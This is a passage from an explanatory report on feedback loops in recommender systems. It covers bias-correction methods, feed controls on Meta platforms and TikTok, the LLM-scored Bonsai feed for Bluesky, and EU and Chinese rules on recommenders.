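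The method assumes that showing someone an item does not affect their responses to other items, or other people's responses, in the same round. This assumption fails for restaurants with limited seats. The method also assumes that a person's response to an item stays the same over time, which excludes boredom and the drifting interests described by the mathematical models. Krauth and colleagues explain how the method could include changing preferences, but they did not test this. Every item must also have some chance of reaching every person in at least one round, so CAFL still requires exploration.

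They tested CAFL only in simulations, using one environment copied from Chaney and colleagues and another built from MovieLens ratings. In both, CAFL predicted ratings better than an uncorrected model, but a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better still. Weighting seems to recover only part of the information that random displays would provide.

With the MovieLens data, CAFL made users' recommendations less alike than the uncorrected model did. In the environment from Chaney and colleagues, both CAFL and the model with random data made them more alike. Removing feedback increased the similarity, so feedback cannot explain the homogenisation there.

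This result complicates Chaney and colleagues' finding that repeated training makes users more alike. Part of the gap Chaney and colleagues measured from the ideal recommender could come from the model's limits rather than the loop. But the two studies are not directly comparable, because Krauth and colleagues averaged overlap over all pairs of users, not just the most similar ones.

A further test compared CAFL with earlier corrections, using 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items. The average squared error was 2.001 without correction, 1.896 with the best earlier method and 1.818 with CAFL, about 9% lower than without correction. But the test was unusually favourable to weighting. Each of a user's 100 top-ranked items was ten times as likely to be recommended as any other item, but the 900 lower-ranked items still made up nearly half of all recommendations. A commercial feed would probably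 show lower-ranked items far less often, which would make the weights larger and noisier. A fixed rule also chose all the recommendations, so the corrected model never influenced its own later data.

Even a perfect correction would fix only the record of a person's preferences. If months of recommendations had given someone a new taste, the corrected data would accurately reflect it, but the person might still wish they had never acquired it.

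### Telling the system what you want

Facebook's "Your Algorithm" tool shows people a list of interests inferred from their activity and lets them correct it by adding or removing topics. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a recent addition, a chatbot prompt where people write what they want to see more of. Meta announced the prompt on 13 October 2026. Language models interpret the requests, and Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*). Meta also says that the system combines these requests with its existing signals.

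Instagram has a similar list of topics, with a separate field for things people want to see less of, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. Instagram tested the list on short videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and the main feed, as Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports. TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter out keywords.

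Many of these controls have limited effects. In 2022 Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which change a post's ranking score "temporarily", according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. The buttons are now called "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can request changes to their feeds by addressing a public post to "Dear Algo". The request lasts three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. TikTok states that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

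Hutchinson reports that Facebook gives a newly added interest extra weight for a limited period. A time limit can be sensible, since someone may want football only during a tournament. The temporary boost also works like exploration that the user has chosen. If the system has never shown someone pottery videos, it has no evidence of whether they would watch them. The boost produces that evidence, and the person's behaviour then presumably determines how much pottery stays in the feed.

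The same approach is less suitable for removing a topic. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both friends move on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. Telling the system to drop the subject should be enough, but if the system treats that instruction as one more signal, reading a single related article could weaken it.

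Suppose a feed contains 20 disaster videos a week, and the user watches 16 of them. The user asks for fewer and gets five, but still watches four because they are hard to ignore. The viewing rate is 80% both before and after the request, so a system that relied on behaviour alone would have no basis for keeping the number low. Inverse propensity weighting would make the problem worse, because it would correctly attribute the drop in views to lower exposure and estimate that the user still watches most of the disaster videos shown.

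Better data cannot resolve a conflict between what people do and what they say they want, so someone has to decide which takes priority. Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt to later behaviour. That seems reasonable, since people can lift a block if they change their minds but can't easily notice that it has silently expired.

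However, behaviour provides more data than user controls do. When Meta built "Show more" and "Show less", it had relatively few examples to learn from, whereas likes and other interactions "generate billions of examples" (Meta, 2022). Meta (2025) also announced that from 16 December 2025 it would add people's interactions with its generative AI features to the data it uses to personalise content and ads. A question to a chatbot about an illness could then be treated as a sign of interest in that illness.

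Resetting a recommender system does not necessarily remove its earlier influence either. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, then personalises them again based on new interactions. People can review the accounts they follow but do not have to unfollow any. This may matter because, in the X experiment, accounts that people followed while the algorithm was on could still influence their feeds after it was off.

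### Feeds that ignore what people click

A feed could avoid the conflict by not learning from its user's behaviour at all. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built such a system at Princeton for the social network Bluesky. It works in four stages:

1. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model suggests sources and a list of things to include or limit, which the user can edit.
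2. The system collects recent posts from those sources.
3. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's instructions. Posts on subjects the user "strongly prefers" score 8 to 10, and the system removes posts that score 0.
4. The system ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, giving each the importance that the user has chosen.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. In 15 of these, they asked the system to filter something out, such as "outrage-farming content" or posts about the United States. One participant liked being able to reply to a post or share it without worrying that the feed would fill up with similar ones.

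Seven reviewers compared 420 posts with the users' written instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant and 7% as posts the system should have excluded. These ratings measure how well the feeds matched the instructions, which may differ from what the users wanted. Some users found their wishes hard to put into words. One could not define a type of unwanted post that was not quite an advertisement, and another struggled to describe their sense of humour.

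The extra control also took effort. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were satisfied after minimal changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. Fourteen of the 15 were academics, and five had used custom feeds before, so a typical user might give up sooner. Several participants wanted to combine written instructions with examples of posts they liked, which would bring back some learning from behaviour.

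Bonsai removes the direct link between a person's clicks and their later recommendations, but other loops can remain. Its popularity score counts likes, replies and reposts, so posts that more people see can rise further. Users can also choose existing Bluesky feeds as sources, including ones that rank posts by engagement. And because a language model drafts the preferences that users edit, the draft might anchor what users say they want, as GPT-4's suggestions anchored annotators' choice of themes. El Malki and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not measure whether the feeds changed what people read or liked.

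Some of their interviewees also complained about ordinary controls. One said asking Twitter for less of something had made no difference, and another said the same of Bluesky. A third had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw political posts, but found Twitter's "not interested" button effective. These are recollections, and people may remember the unwanted posts that got through better than the ones a filter stopped.

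Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline. Bots like those in Hosseinmardi and colleagues' YouTube study could run both tests. Researchers could give several bots identical histories and have half of them press "show less". In each half, some bots would then watch every video on the topic that appeared, and others would skip them. Comparing the groups would show whether the control works and how quickly later viewing can undo its effect.

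### Legal duties in the EU and China

The EU's Digital Services Act has two main rules on recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose between them directly. Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling (using personal data to infer things such as someone's interests). Trattner points out that neither article gives users a general right to a full reset.

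The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend letting users reset their recommendations completely and permanently, and giving them feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when assessing whether a platform meets its duties to protect children. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on unfair personalisation. Australia has proposed a law that would let users opt out of algorithms (Mineo, 2026, *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*).

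China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and are not limited to very large platforms. They require companies to tell users when an algorithm is making recommendations and to publish its basic principles and purpose. Companies must offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. They must also let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that are used for recommendations. Deleting a tag changes the recorded preference directly, but unless the system also keeps a record of the deletion, it could infer the same interest again from later clicks.

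Requiring platforms to explain their recommenders changes the feedback loop only if people act on the explanations, and many may not. Few people clicked the news banner in Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment, but that banner did not explain the algorithm, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would respond to explanations.

An option without profiling stops people's past behaviour from affecting what they see, but only if they choose it. The closest evidence comes from experiments with chronological feeds. El Malki and colleagues report that in Meta's 2020 experiments, such feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. They also cite a group of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for a long period, and who saw about 38% fewer posts a day as of November 2021. Platforms that earn money from advertising therefore have little reason to promote an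 option without profiling.

These experiments measured the effect of using a different feed, but the law only requires platforms to offer one. If a tenth of Facebook's users switched and each spent 20% less time on the platform, total time would fall by about 2%, assuming their use had been average. People who switch may also differ from those who don't, as was true of users who had chosen X's chronological feed. To measure the effect of this requirement, researchers would need to vary whether people are offered the option, or how easy it is to find, and follow everyone, including those who don't switch.

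A list of the most-viewed videos can replace recommendations based on personal profiles, but it creates its own feedback loop because a place on the list brings a video more views, which help keep it there.
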